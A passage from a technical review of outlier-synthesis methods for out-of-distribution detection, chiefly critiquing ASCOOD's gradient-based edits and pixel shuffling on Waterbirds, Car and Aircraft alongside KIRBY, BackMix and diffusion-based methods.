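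With all 1,000 ImageNet classes known, SynOOD's fine-tuning lowered the detector's average FPR95 on four conventional test sets from 25.4% to 14.3%. The best competing method had 17.5%. Almost all the improvement came from Places and Textures. On SUN, a collection of scenes like Places, FPR95 stayed at 20.5%, so learning about backgrounds cannot fully explain the improvement.

The synthetic images are meant to imitate outliers similar to the known classes, but the gain on such outliers was small. FPR95 fell from 74.7% to 71.7%, and AUROC rose from 75.5% to 77.6%, compared with 82.2% for a method trained on all of ImageNet. Li, Jiang and colleagues did not test spurious or fine-grained OOD.

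### Traces of editing

An edited image may contain smears, sharp edges or unnatural textures. A rejection network could reach a low training loss by detecting these traces, without learning anything about missing objects. It would separate its training outliers almost perfectly but accept real OOD photographs, which have no such traces.

Kim and colleagues built up KIRBY's outliers one step at a time. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

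| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random region erased | 95.16 | 83.35 |
| Object region erased | 95.30 | 84.28 |
| Object region erased and inpainted | 96.33 | 87.76 |
| As above, with background crops | 97.03 | 89.50 |

Inpainting helped more than locating the object. This fits the idea that a visible hole makes the outliers too easy to recognise. Erasing a random region worked almost as well as erasing the object and still beat MSP, whose AUROC was 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on STL-10. Much of KIRBY's advantage over MSP therefore does not depend on finding the object. However, Kim and colleagues compared random and object regions only without inpainting. This may understate the value of the activation map, because the hole may have been so conspicuous that its position hardly mattered.

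A direct check would be to inpaint a patch of background the same size as the object and leave the object in place. The network should accept this image if it has learned to detect missing objects, but reject it if it has learned to detect the smears left by inpainting. The ablation does not include this control.

KIRBY uses the background crops in the last row to address the traces that inpainting leaves. Half of the time during training, it replaces the inpainted image with the patch farthest from the inpainted area, enlarged to full size. The patch contains no inpainting, but enlarging it adds blur, which the model could learn to use as a cue.

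Traces of editing in the test images can also distort the evaluation. Before developing BackMix, Wang and colleagues cut objects out of photographs using human-drawn outlines and trained networks on different versions of the images. The table gives accuracy on 12 known classes, then AUROC against six unseen ones, both in percent. The photographs of unseen classes are always unedited.

| Training images | Known classes in original photographs | Known classes on swapped backgrounds |
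|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80.1 / 67.2 | 69.3 / 59.0 |
| Objects on plain grey | 17.9 / 52.7 | 30.2 / 53.0 |
| Objects on other backgrounds | 76.4 / 69.5 | 87.3 / 83.6 |

The network trained on other backgrounds classified edited pictures better than real ones, probably because the cut edges revealed the object's outline. The edges may also have raised its AUROC of 83.6%, which was measured on edited known images and unedited unseen ones. When neither group was edited, its AUROC was 69.5%, only 2.3 points higher than with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

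A poor replacement for the background can fail badly. A network that had seen only grey backgrounds in training classified just 17.9% of ordinary photographs correctly.

Diffusion models leave subtler traces. Every SONA outlier has passed through the model's encoder and decoder, while the known images have not. Passing the known images through both as well would be a sensible precaution. Still, SONA's improvement on real photographs shows that its classifier learned more than these traces.

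### Outliers that still contain the object

An edit can also remove too little. In the linear example, suppose half the duck remains, so s is no longer zero. If the classifier still favours "waterbird", the gradient with respect to a is positive, and training reduces the weights on both the bird's shape and the water. The classifier then becomes less confident about real ducks, so it may reject more valid images, or accept more outliers if the user lowers the threshold to compensate.

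Activation maps make this error likely because they highlight only the regions most useful to the classifier, as Wang and colleagues point out. A map may cover a duck's head but not its body. BackMix reduces the effect of this error by pasting over only a quarter of the target image, so the correct object usually still dominates. KIRBY lacks this protection because it labels everything that remains as OOD.

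KIRBY's performance therefore depends on the choice of map. Its average FPR95 was 38.2% with maps from the first block of the classifier's layers and 30.8% with maps from the last block. Kim and colleagues explain that early layers respond to edges and textures, so their maps may miss parts of the object. A map based on pixel gradients worked nearly as well as the best map on CIFAR-10, but on STL-10 its FPR95 was 72.0%, compared with 44.9% for the best map. On a dataset like Waterbirds, the map could also mark the water and miss the bird. KIRBY would then erase the water, leave the bird, and train the rejection network to reject waterbirds.

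Generative methods can also produce images that still belong to the original class. If SONA adds too little noise, the diffusion model restores the original picture, so SONA steers away from the original class. SynOOD has no separate step to confirm that the object is gone. One of its published examples turns a cheeseburger into its separate ingredients, which a user might reasonably still want labelled "cheeseburger". Dream-OOD's unlikely samples could also be unusual but valid members of the class.

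One response is to make the label depend on how much of the object remains. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Virtual Outlier Smoothing* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces VoSo, which perturbs the regions of a training image that define its class and softens the label instead of treating the result as a complete outlier. MixOE also softens labels but blends in outside images, while VoSo and KIRBY need only the training images. Soft labels still depend on a good estimate of how much of the object is missing, and the visible area may be a poor measure, since removing a duck's beak removes little area but an important feature.

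For fine-grained OOD detection, outliers that keep part of the object may be useful. Removing a whole airliner leaves sky and runway, which teaches the classifier nothing about unseen airliners, while removing only a wingtip leaves an image that shares most features with a known class, as a real unseen variant would. But a known airliner photographed with its wingtip out of view looks much the same, so a hard OOD label would penalise valid images too.

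### Training images or a generative model

A generative model can supply details that the training images lack. In the earlier example of two airliners with plain wingtips, erasing or mixing existing pixels would not produce the upturned wingtips of the unseen variant. A diffusion model trained on images of such wingtips could draw them, and training on the results would encourage the classifier to learn the feature. Someone would still have to choose the right prompt, and the model would have to change the wingtips without altering anything else. The published results for SONA and SynOOD on ImageNet's broad classes do not show that either method can make such a precise edit.

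This knowledge comes from outside images, even if the user collects none. Stable Diffusion and CLIP learned from huge web collections, which may well include the classes that the benchmarks treat as unknown. SONA also takes its replacement classes from the 800 ImageNet classes outside its training set. Using prompts from a web collection instead lowered AUROC on similar outliers only from 88.4% to 87.3%, so this choice matters little. Outside knowledge alone is not enough, since Dream-OOD also uses Stable Diffusion and does worse than MSP on the same outliers. In SynOOD's ablation, generating images directly from the negative labels gave an FPR95 of 21.9%, compared with 14.3% when starting from training photographs.

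The advantage is likely to shrink when the generative model has been trained on few similar images. Regmi argues that relying on a foundation model's knowledge limits these methods in highly novel settings, and that they need heavy computation and careful prompts. A hospital with an unusual type of scan could run KIRBY or BackMix without finding a model that can generate realistic scans of that type. Gao, He and Pu (2024) warn in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* that generated images may also complicate training. They propose using a small number of outliers in the diffusion model's compressed representation instead.

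In Regmi's ImageNet-100 experiments, ASCOOD, which edits training images by adding pixel attributions, had an average FPR95 of 23.1% on three conventional test sets, compared with 36.0% for Dream-OOD. Dream-OOD was better on the plants and animals of iNaturalist (14.5% against 18.1%) but much worse on textures (60.7% against 25.2%). Their AUROCs on SSB-hard were almost equal, at 83.9% for ASCOOD and 83.3% for Dream-OOD, so the extra knowledge in Dream-OOD's generative model gave no clear advantage on outliers that resemble known classes.

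Regmi's comparisons on Waterbirds, CelebA, Aircraft and Car do not cover KIRBY, BackMix, VoSo, SONA or SynOOD. Object removal most naturally produces an image of an empty lake, but the main results for these five methods include no test on empty lakes.

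## Making outliers by adding pixel attributions to an image

Like KIRBY, ASCOOD makes its outliers from training photographs. It shifts the colours of the pixels that most influence the classifier's output, in the direction that raises the logit of the correct class, rather than cutting out the object or painting over it. It then trains the classifier to be uncertain about the altered picture. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi describes the colour shift as approximately destroying an image's invariant features while preserving its environmental ones. The pixel attributions come from the classifier as it trains, so ASCOOD needs no second network, inpainting or image generator, and it can make new outliers for every batch.

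### From gradient to outlier

The attribution is the gradient of the true class's logit z_c with respect to the image x:

G = ∂z_c / ∂x

G has one entry for every colour value in the image. An entry of 0.5 means that raising the corresponding colour value by a small amount δ raises the logit by about 0.5δ. If the entry is negative, lowering the colour value slightly raises the logit.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this gradient to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class. In a linear classifier, z_c = wᵀx + b, the weights w show how much each pixel affects z_c. Near a given image, a linear function with G in place of w approximates a deep network. A small change to the pixels with the largest entries in G therefore affects the logit most, so one can expect these pixels to lie on the object.

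ASCOOD turns the gradient into an outlier in three steps:

1. Compute G for a training image with the current network.
2. Keep the p_inv percent of entries that are largest in absolute value and set the others to zero. The result is G_inv.
3. Add a multiple of G_inv to the image: x′ = x + α G_inv.

Regmi sets p_inv to 10% for Waterbirds, so about 15,000 of the 150,000 colour values in an image change.

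The effect on the logit follows from the linear approximation:

z_c(x′) ≈ z_c(x) + Gᵀ(α G_inv) = z_c(x) + α ‖G_inv‖²

The last step works because each kept entry is multiplied by itself and each dropped entry by zero. These products add up to a sum of squares, which can't be negative, so to first order the logit rises unless every kept entry is zero.

For an image with only four values and G = (0.5, −0.2, 0.05, 0.01), keeping half the entries gives G_inv = (0.5, −0.2, 0, 0) and raises the logit by α(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.29α. Keeping all four would raise it by 0.2926α, so the two dropped entries contribute less than 1% of the rise. ASCOOD can therefore leave much of the image unchanged and still raise the logit almost as much.

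ODIN also nudges an image along a gradient, but it moves every value by the same distance. ASCOOD moves each selected value in proportion to its gradient, and does so during training.

### Can an edit strengthen the class evidence and destroy the class?

In a linear classifier, adding only the largest attributions to an image strengthens the features the classifier already weights most. Suppose the log-odds of "waterbird" are 2s + b, where s describes the bird's shape and b the background, and both equal 1 for some photograph. The gradient is (2, 1). Adding only the larger entry, scaled by α = 0.5, raises s from 1 to 2 and leaves b unchanged, so the log-odds rise from 3 to 5. Training the classifier to be uncertain about this "outlier" would reduce the weight on shape twice as fast as the weight on the background, when the background weight should fall faster.

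ASCOOD therefore depends on deep networks responding to patterns that people would not recognise as the object. An ordinary network's gradient tends to look like noise, and adding enough of it can make a beak or a foot hard for people to recognise while increasing the network's evidence for "waterbird". The result counts as an outlier here because invariant features are those that people judge to define the class. If the gradient were shaped like a bird, adding it would make the bird clearer, and the outlier label would be wrong. Regmi's examples, from late in training on Waterbirds, show visibly altered birds.

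### How large the edit is

The formula for the rise in the logit holds only for small steps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says the linear approximation is faithful only in a tiny region around the image. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) explains that for networks built from linear pieces, which include most image classifiers, the approximation is exact within a region where the same internal units stay active. It may remain good across many neighbouring regions if the gradient changes little between them.

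A large step can have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a logit depends on a single value u as z = 4 − (u − 1)², and u starts at 0.5, where the gradient is 1. With α = 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.1 and the true rise is 0.09. With α = 2, the predicted rise is 2, but the step overshoots the peak and the logit falls by 2. Many small steps, each with a fresh gradient, would avoid this, but ASCOOD takes only one step.

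On Waterbirds, α starts at 300 and falls to 30, and each selected value moves by α times its gradient. Suppose the linear formula predicts a rise of 10 in the logit at α = 30, spread evenly over 15,000 entries. The gradients would then be about 0.005, and each selected value would move by about 0.14, which is easy to see on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At α = 300, the same gradients would move each value by 1.4, more than the whole range from black to white, and the predicted rise would be 100. The linear formula is very unlikely to hold over such a large step, so the strongest edits may not raise the logit at all.

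The fine-grained datasets are at the other extreme. Regmi's supplementary material lists α = 0.1 for Car and Aircraft, although one passage gives 1 for what appear to be the same experiments. These images have 448 × 448 pixels, so p_inv = 10% selects about 60,000 values. A predicted rise of 10 would then change each selected value by only about 0.004 at α = 0.1, roughly one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph, or by about 0.013 at α = 1. The aircraft would still look the same after editing unless the gradients were extremely steep.

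Regmi argues that a sufficiently high α destroys the invariant features. That is plausible for Waterbirds but doubtful for Car and Aircraft, where the outliers are probably near-copies of training images and have a higher logit. The network must then produce opposite outputs for two almost identical images, which it can do only if its confidence drops when the pixels move along its own gradient. This training may still help detect unseen aircraft, but that would not be because the outliers lack class features.

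### Addition against subtraction

Subtracting αG_inv changes the same pixels by the same amounts as adding it, so it should disturb the object about as much. However, addition raises the logit, while subtraction lowers it. Regmi argues that the network is already more uncertain about the subtracted images, so training on them adds little. Images made by addition are harder because the network favours the correct class even more strongly than before.

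Suppose a classifier with 150 classes gives the true class a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0, which makes it 99.3% confident. If subtracting the attributions lowers the true logit by 10, every class gets the same probability. This is already the training target for outliers, so the classifier has nothing to correct. If adding the attributions raises the true logit by 10, the confidence is almost 100%, nearly as far from that target as possible.

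The argument is weaker with two classes. If the logits are 4 for waterbird and 0 for landbird, subtracting 3 from the waterbird logit reduces confidence from 98% to 73%, but subtracting 8 makes the network 98% confident in "landbird". So a large subtraction could also produce a hard outlier, one that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class.

Regmi compared the two edits on Car and Aircraft. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent for unseen classes.

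| Measure | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Car, FPR95 | 40.76 ± 1.13 | 60.20 ± 1.91 |
| Car, AUROC | 91.86 ± 0.20 | 86.27 ± 0.34 |
| Aircraft, FPR95 | 47.94 ± 5.38 | 50.15 ± 4.80 |
| Aircraft, AUROC | 89.75 ± 1.01 | 83.64 ± 0.82 |

On Car, addition is better by 19 points of FPR95, many times the spread between runs. On Aircraft, the 2-point difference in FPR95 is well within the spread, but the 6-point difference in AUROC is not. Addition seems to improve the ranking of most aircraft images but to help little with the known aircraft that are hardest for the classifier, which determine the FPR95 threshold.

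Subtraction seems to help little. An ordinary classifier with the same post-hoc scores that ASCOOD uses on these datasets has an FPR95 of 56.25% on Car and 52.23% on Aircraft, about the same as a classifier trained with subtraction. Addition also gave slightly higher accuracy than subtraction on the known classes (94.2% against 93.6% on Car, and 89.6% against 87.4% on Aircraft). Subtraction did better only on conventional OOD detection on Car, where its FPR95 was 2.0%, compared with 4.3% for addition.

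Because α is small on these datasets, the linear approximation is more likely to hold, so adding and subtracting the attributions probably move the logit in opposite directions, as intended. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the sign matters. It also fits Dietterich and Guyer's account of the outliers that detectors accept, because addition, unlike subtraction, trains the network on images with unusually strong evidence for a known class.

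Regmi also tried the gradient of the softmax probability in place of the gradient of the logit. It gave an FPR95 of 42.11% on Car and 50.07% on Aircraft, no more than about two points worse. By the rules of calculus, the gradient of the probability p_c is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c ( ∂z_c/∂x − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x )

As p_c approaches 1, the two terms in the brackets cancel. At 99% confidence, the bracketed expression is about a hundredth the size of a typical difference between logit gradients, so this variant edits confident images far less. It still works nearly as well, which suggests that the exact size of the edit is not critical on these two datasets.

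### Lowering α during training

The size of α matters a great deal on Waterbirds. The classifier computes the gradient G while it is still learning, and early in training it can barely identify which pixels make a bird a waterbird, so a small edit based on G may leave the bird intact. Regmi therefore starts with a large α, which disturbs the image heavily even if G is inaccurate, and lowers it linearly as G improves, so that later outliers lie closer to real birds. Lowering α from 300 to 30 over 30 epochs reduces it by about 9 per epoch.

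The table shows FPR95 in percent for different choices of α on Waterbirds, with p_inv at 10%.

| α | Spurious OOD | Conventional OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.92 ± 2.20 | 15.47 ± 1.28 |
| 100 | 15.93 ± 1.81 | 12.34 ± 0.77 |
| 30 | 17.26 ± 1.19 | 10.18 ± 0.54 |
| 10 | 35.73 ± 6.31 | 18.41 ± 1.49 |
| 300 falling to 30 | 11.37 ± 0.42 | 10.02 ± 0.38 |

Fixed α values from 30 to 300 give similar error on spurious OOD images, but the error doubles at 10. Plots of the classifier's features suggest why. The outliers are clearly separate from the birds at α = 300, partly overlap with them at 30, and overlap heavily at 1. When α is too small, the edited images still look like birds, which causes the same problem as a KIRBY outlier that still contains the object.

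The falling schedule beats the best fixed value by 4.6 points. Its average α is 165, between two fixed values that both do worse, so a well-chosen middle value alone does not explain the gain. The gain may come from the order, as Regmi proposes, or from exposure to outliers of many different strengths. A schedule rising from 30 to 300 would have the same average and would test whether the order matters, but the comparison includes only fixed and falling values.

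The schedule did not help with fine-grained OOD or on the conventional benchmarks. On CelebA, lowering α from 50 to 30 gave an FPR95 of 46.61 ± 0.63% on spurious OOD, compared with 47.99 ± 7.47% at a fixed 30. The average hardly changed, but results varied much less between runs. Even so, Regmi's main CelebA result uses outliers made with Gaussian noise instead of gradients.

The best α thus ranges from 0.1 to 300 across datasets. Part of this range must come from differences in gradient size, which depends on the image resolution and the network. Dividing G_inv by its length before adding it would make α comparable between datasets, since α would then be the total size of the edit. With the current formula, users have to find α by trial, and a poor choice can greatly increase the error. On Waterbirds, a fixed α of 10 gives three times the error of the schedule.

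### Shuffling the selected pixels

Regmi also proposes a simpler edit, invariant pixel shuffling, which uses the gradient only to choose pixels. It moves the chosen pixels to each other's positions at random and leaves the rest of the image alone. In the notation used earlier,

x′ = τ( shuffle(z_inv), z_e )

Shuffling pixels keeps every colour in the image but scrambles the arrangement that makes a beak recognisable. It does not use α, and the size of the edit depends only on how many pixels move and how much their colours differ.

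A pixel's three colour values share one position, so the method first computes a single score for each pixel. According to the supplementary material, this score is the sum of exp(G) over the three colours, and the method shuffles together the p_inv percent of pixels with the highest scores. The exponential makes this selection differ from the one in gradient addition. A gradient of 0.5 gives 1.65, a gradient of 0 gives 1, and a gradient of −0.5 gives 0.61, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient ranks below a pixel with no influence.

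In the four-value example, suppose each value of G = (0.5, −0.2, 0.05, 0.01) belongs to one grey pixel. The exponentials are 1.65, 0.82, 1.05 and 1.01. Gradient addition changes the first and second pixels, whereas shuffling picks the first and third. If the pixels are 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, swapping those two gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. To first order, the logit changes by 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.225. With other pixel values it could rise, so shuffling does not systematically produce outliers with a higher logit.

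This hardly matters on Waterbirds, where shuffling 5% of the pixels gave an FPR95 of 13.21% on spurious OOD, close to the 11.37% of gradient addition with the falling schedule and far below the 60.41% of MSP with an ordinary classifier. Most of ASCOOD's advantage on empty scenes therefore does not require a higher logit. Disturbing the right pixels and leaving the background recognisable seems to be enough, at least when combined with the rest of ASCOOD's training.

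On Car, shuffling 10% of the pixels gave an FPR95 of 63.84%, 23 points worse than addition and slightly worse than subtraction. On Aircraft, its FPR95 of 47.98% was about the same as addition's, but its AUROC was only 83.87%, against 89.75%. A car with scrambled pixels probably looks too unlike a real car to help detect unseen car models. It is useful for more distant outliers, and on conventional OOD, shuffling had an FPR95 of 2.1% on Car, half that of addition.

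Shuffling also did better with CIFAR-100 as the known data, where all the outliers are conventional. Its average FPR95 was 29.90%, compared with 39.23% for gradient addition at its best α. Regmi suggests that addition suits datasets on which the classifier is accurate, because the gradient marks the right features only when the classifier is accurate, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only about 77%. Invariant shuffling uses the same gradient only to choose positions, not to decide how each value changes, so errors in G may harm it less.

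## Whether pixel attribution finds the features that define a class

ASCOOD takes its pixel attributions from the classifier it is training. Regmi argues that the gradient is larger on invariant pixels than on environmental ones. But the gradient measures what the classifier responds to, which may not be what defines the class. If the classifier relies on background water to identify a bird, the largest gradients may lie on the water. Editing those pixels would destroy the background and keep the bird, and training would then teach the classifier to be uncertain about birds. The risk is greatest on datasets with strong spurious correlations, which are among those the method is meant for.

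### When the gradient selects the background

Suppose the log-odds of "waterbird" are s + 3b, where s describes the bird's shape and b the background, and both equal 1 for a duck on a lake. The gradient with respect to (s, b) is (1, 3), so a mask that keeps only the larger entry selects the background.

If the edit destroys the selected feature, b falls to 0 and s stays at 1. The resulting "outlier" is a duck without its lake, and the classifier calls it a waterbird with 73% confidence. Training towards 50% lowers the weight on shape at a rate of 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23, but leaves the weight on the background unchanged because b is 0. The classifier now depends even more on water, so the next mask will select the water again.

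The result is better if the edit strengthens the selected feature. With α = 0.5, adding the masked gradient raises b from 1 to 2.5. Training then lowers the background weight 2.5 times as fast as the shape weight, which partly corrects the mistake. Gradient addition may have the same advantage in a deep network if the step is small enough to raise the logit. Shuffling lacks this advantage because it breaks up whatever the mask selects.

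Ordinary training images can also break the circle. Suppose 10% of waterbirds are on land (b = −1) and 10% of landbirds are on water. The classifier gets these exceptions wrong, so they have a large effect on the classification loss. Averaged over all training images, that loss raises the shape weight at a rate of 0.10 and lowers the background weight at a rate of 0.07. The shape weight still falls overall if the uncertainty loss counts as much as the classification loss, but rises if it counts a tenth as much. The outcome depends on how many training images contradict the correlation and how much the uncertainty loss counts. Without exceptions, the classification loss would not favour shape over background.

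### Accuracy under a strong correlation

Regmi replies that the attributions improve as the classifier learns, so good accuracy is a sign of a reliable gradient. That is plausible for Car and Aircraft, since a classifier could hardly distinguish 150 car models by the background alone.

Accuracy is weaker evidence on Waterbirds, where ASCOOD's classifier is 93.59% accurate, against 93.72% for ordinary training. If the test images have the same 90% correlation as the training images, a classifier that uses only the background would reach 90%. An accuracy of 93.6% could then mean 98% on birds with the usual background and only 54% on the others. If the test set has equal numbers of birds on each background, the background alone gives 50%, and 93.6% is strong evidence that the classifier has learned to recognise the birds. Interpreting the average therefore requires knowing the test set's correlation.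 Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that validation and test images often share the training data's spurious correlation, so accuracy can stay high even when a classifier relies on it.

Separate accuracies for each combination of bird and background are more informative. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports them for a different classifier on 1,000 Waterbirds test images. Given only the backgrounds, the classifier was 61.3% accurate overall, but above 90% in two of the four combinations and below 35% in the other two. If the two high-accuracy combinations made up 90% of the test set, its overall accuracy from backgrounds alone would be between 85% and 91%.

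The same classifier was 84.1% accurate when given only the objects and 84.7% accurate on whole images, so it had evidently also learned to recognise the birds. However, the object masks came from the model's own processing and may not match the birds' true outlines.

Regmi also trains ASCOOD's Waterbirds classifier by fine-tuning a network that has already learned general features from ImageNet. This makes the worst case less likely than training from scratch would. However, even a classifier that has learned the right feature can have misleading gradients.

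### What passing a sanity check means

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for attribution methods. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on randomly permuted labels. If attributions reflect what the network has learned, they should change substantially in both cases. Plain gradients, which ASCOOD uses, passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed.

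A gradient can pass these tests without marking the object. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so it changes whenever they do. The gradient (1, 3) in the example above would therefore pass, but it would select the wrong feature because it correctly describes a classifier that relies on water. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

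Adebayo and colleagues also warn against judging attributions by eye. An edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data, produced maps that looked much like those of some attribution methods. The same caution applies to ASCOOD's four published pictures of edited birds, which show that the edit can alter a bird but not how often it does so or how much of the background changes too.

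### Large gradients can miss the informative pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients are more useful for classification. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixel values of each image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of values, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other values to zero.
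3. Train a new network on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

The difference should be positive if large gradients mark the informative pixels. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. ASCOOD usually selects 5% or 10% of the pixels, well within that range.

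The test measures how useful pixels are to a new network, so pixels can score well even if they lie in the background rather than on the object. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the class feature was. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and an uninformative square pattern in the other, with the positions chosen at random. Their networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the square changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradients were large on both the digit and the square.

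When the digit was always in the top half, the gradients marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient for one image also marks places where the class feature appears in other images, which they call "feature leakage". Birds also appear in different places in different photographs, so a bird classifier could have large gradients on the background even if it ignored the background.

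Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of BlockMNIST, in which each input has d blocks and the class signal appears in one of the first d/2. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they show that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in all of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. With ten blocks, the gradient is equally large in five, only one of which contains the signal, so a mask that kept one of the five at random would keep the signal 20% of the time. The theorem does not prove that every trained network behaves this way.

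Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered slightly to mislead them, did much better on these tests. Adversarial training might help ASCOOD choose which pixels to shuffle, but it could make gradient addition worse, because adding a bird-shaped gradient would make the bird clearer.

### Shortcuts that the experimenter knows about

Experimenters can also train a classifier to rely on a known shortcut and check whether the attributions highlight it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added hospital tags, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They compared classifiers that relied on these signals with ones that did not.

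They measured how similar each gradient map was to an ideal map marking only the tag, where 1 means identical. On photographs of dogs, the similarity was 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. On X-rays of hands, it was 0.65 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. Large gradients on a conspicuous object are therefore poor evidence that the classifier uses it. All four attribution methods they tested were poor at revealing reliance on background blur.

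*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tests plain gradients and four other methods on bird photographs with planted artefacts. According to Adebayo and colleagues, that work also found attributions ineffective for artefacts that are hard to see. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. ASCOOD requires enough of the largest gradients to fall on the class feature, whether or not the attributions reveal the shortcut to a person.

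Delzer and Bender tested methods for correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts, using small datasets with very strong correlations. Several of these methods need to know which training images contain the shortcut. SpRAy is meant to identify those images by clustering attribution maps, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or few images contradicted the correlation. The clustering may be partly responsible, and SpRAy uses a different attribution method from ASCOOD. Correction methods based on explanations still generally did better than the alternatives, so imperfect attributions can be useful. Some of these methods also use outside knowledge. One penalises attributions in regions that an expert has marked as irrelevant, whereas ASCOOD has no external check on which regions matter.

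### The missing comparison with bird outlines

Waterbirds allows a direct test because its makers cut the birds out of their original photographs using masks that outline each bird. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes using these masks to replace the background while leaving the bird unchanged. Researchers could use the same masks to compare the share of the top 10% of gradient entries that falls on the bird with the bird's share of the image. Measuring this after every epoch would test whether the attributions improve during training, and repeating it at different correlations between bird type and background would test for circularity.

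Regmi motivates ASCOOD with an imaginary "oracle" map that marks the invariant features exactly, but the ablations do not test the real bird masks as that map. Such a test would measure how much error remains when the edit is certain to change the bird's pixels.

An attribution map can overlap the object's outline without showing how strongly the classifier also uses the background. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) compares object masks with maps from GradCAM, a coarser attribution method, on a different dataset. The overlap was similar for all the models, but adding noise to the objects or backgrounds revealed large differences in how much the models relied on each.

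### How many gradient entries to keep

Regmi's ablations give indirect evidence. The table shows FPR95 in percent for spurious OOD on Waterbirds when ASCOOD keeps different shares of the gradient.

| Entries kept | α fixed at 30 | α falling from 300 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.41 ± 2.52 | 14.50 ± 0.37 |
| 10% | 17.26 ± 1.19 | 11.37 ± 0.42 |
| 30% | 18.18 ± 1.13 | 11.74 ± 1.19 |
| 100% | 17.29 ± 1.65 | 13.92 ± 1.38 |

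Keeping 10% of the entries instead of all of them lowers the error by 2.6 points with the falling schedule but makes no difference with a fixed α. On Car and Aircraft, keeping 10% is better by 2.2 and 0.5 points, but both differences are within the spread between runs.

Even with all entries kept, each value changes in proportion to its gradient, so the edit is still concentrated on the pixels with the largest gradients. The comparison therefore tests only whether removing the small changes elsewhere helps, and does not show that the location of the edit is unimportant. The poor results at 1% are also hard to interpret, because keeping fewer entries makes the whole edit smaller, which can itself raise the error.

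Regmi accepts that the share of entries is not critical and says the edit still destroys invariant features because gradients are higher there. But the ablation does not test whether gradients are higher at invariant features, which is the assumption in question.

### Random against attributed shuffling

Shuffling is a cleaner comparison because the gradient affects only which pixels move. The table gives FPR95 in percent for spurious OOD on Waterbirds. "Invariant" shuffling selects pixels by their attributions.

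| Pixels shuffled | Random | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.48 ± 1.18 | 13.21 ± 1.24 |
| 10% | 24.32 ± 2.09 | 14.80 ± 0.19 |
| 15% | 28.71 ± 2.45 | 17.63 ± 3.78 |
| 20% | 30.23 ± 3.79 | 20.91 ± 1.20 |
| 30% | 32.43 ± 3.45 | 28.02 ± 1.76 |
| 100% | 45.16 ± 2.75 | 45.16 ± 2.75 |

Choosing which pixels to shuffle by attribution works better than choosing them at random at every share except 100%, where the two methods are identical. Shuffling the same number of pixels may change an image by different amounts, depending on their colours. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because shuffling 10% of the pixels by attribution works better than shuffling any tested share at random.

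This is the best evidence that the worst case does not occur on Waterbirds. If the gradient mostly selected water, invariant shuffling would scramble the background and leave the bird intact, so it should do worse than random shuffling. The evidence covers only one correlation strength, about 0.9, and a network pre-trained on ImageNet. A stronger correlation could produce a different result.

Random shuffling, however, is surprisingly effective. Moving 5% of the pixels at random leaves most of the bird in place, so the image is hardly an outlier by Regmi's definition. Training on such images still gives an FPR95 of 19.48%, compared with 60.41% for MSP on an ordinary classifier. Erasing random regions was similarly effective for KIRBY.

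### How much of the gain attribution explains

On Waterbirds, randomly shuffling 5% of the pixels lowers FPR95 by 40.9 points from the MSP baseline, and choosing the pixels by attribution lowers it by another 6.3. Attribution therefore accounts for about 13% of the total improvement. Its share rises to about a third if the baseline is instead the best post-hoc score for an ordinary classifier in Regmi's comparison, which has an FPR95 of 31.71%. Random shuffling also reaches an AUROC of 96.5%, one point below ASCOOD's best result. Most of the improvement thus comes from random shuffling combined with the rest of the training and scoring procedure.

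The table compares the best FPR95, in percent, for each kind of edit on four datasets. The outliers are spurious for Waterbirds and CelebA and conventional for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Edit | Waterbirds | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffling | 19.48 | 52.79 | 7.69 | 34.15 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.48 | 42.62 | 8.61 | 42.64 |
| Invariant shuffling | 13.21 | 47.27 | 7.84 | 29.90 |
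| Gradient addition | 11.37 | 46.61 | 9.28 | 39.23 |

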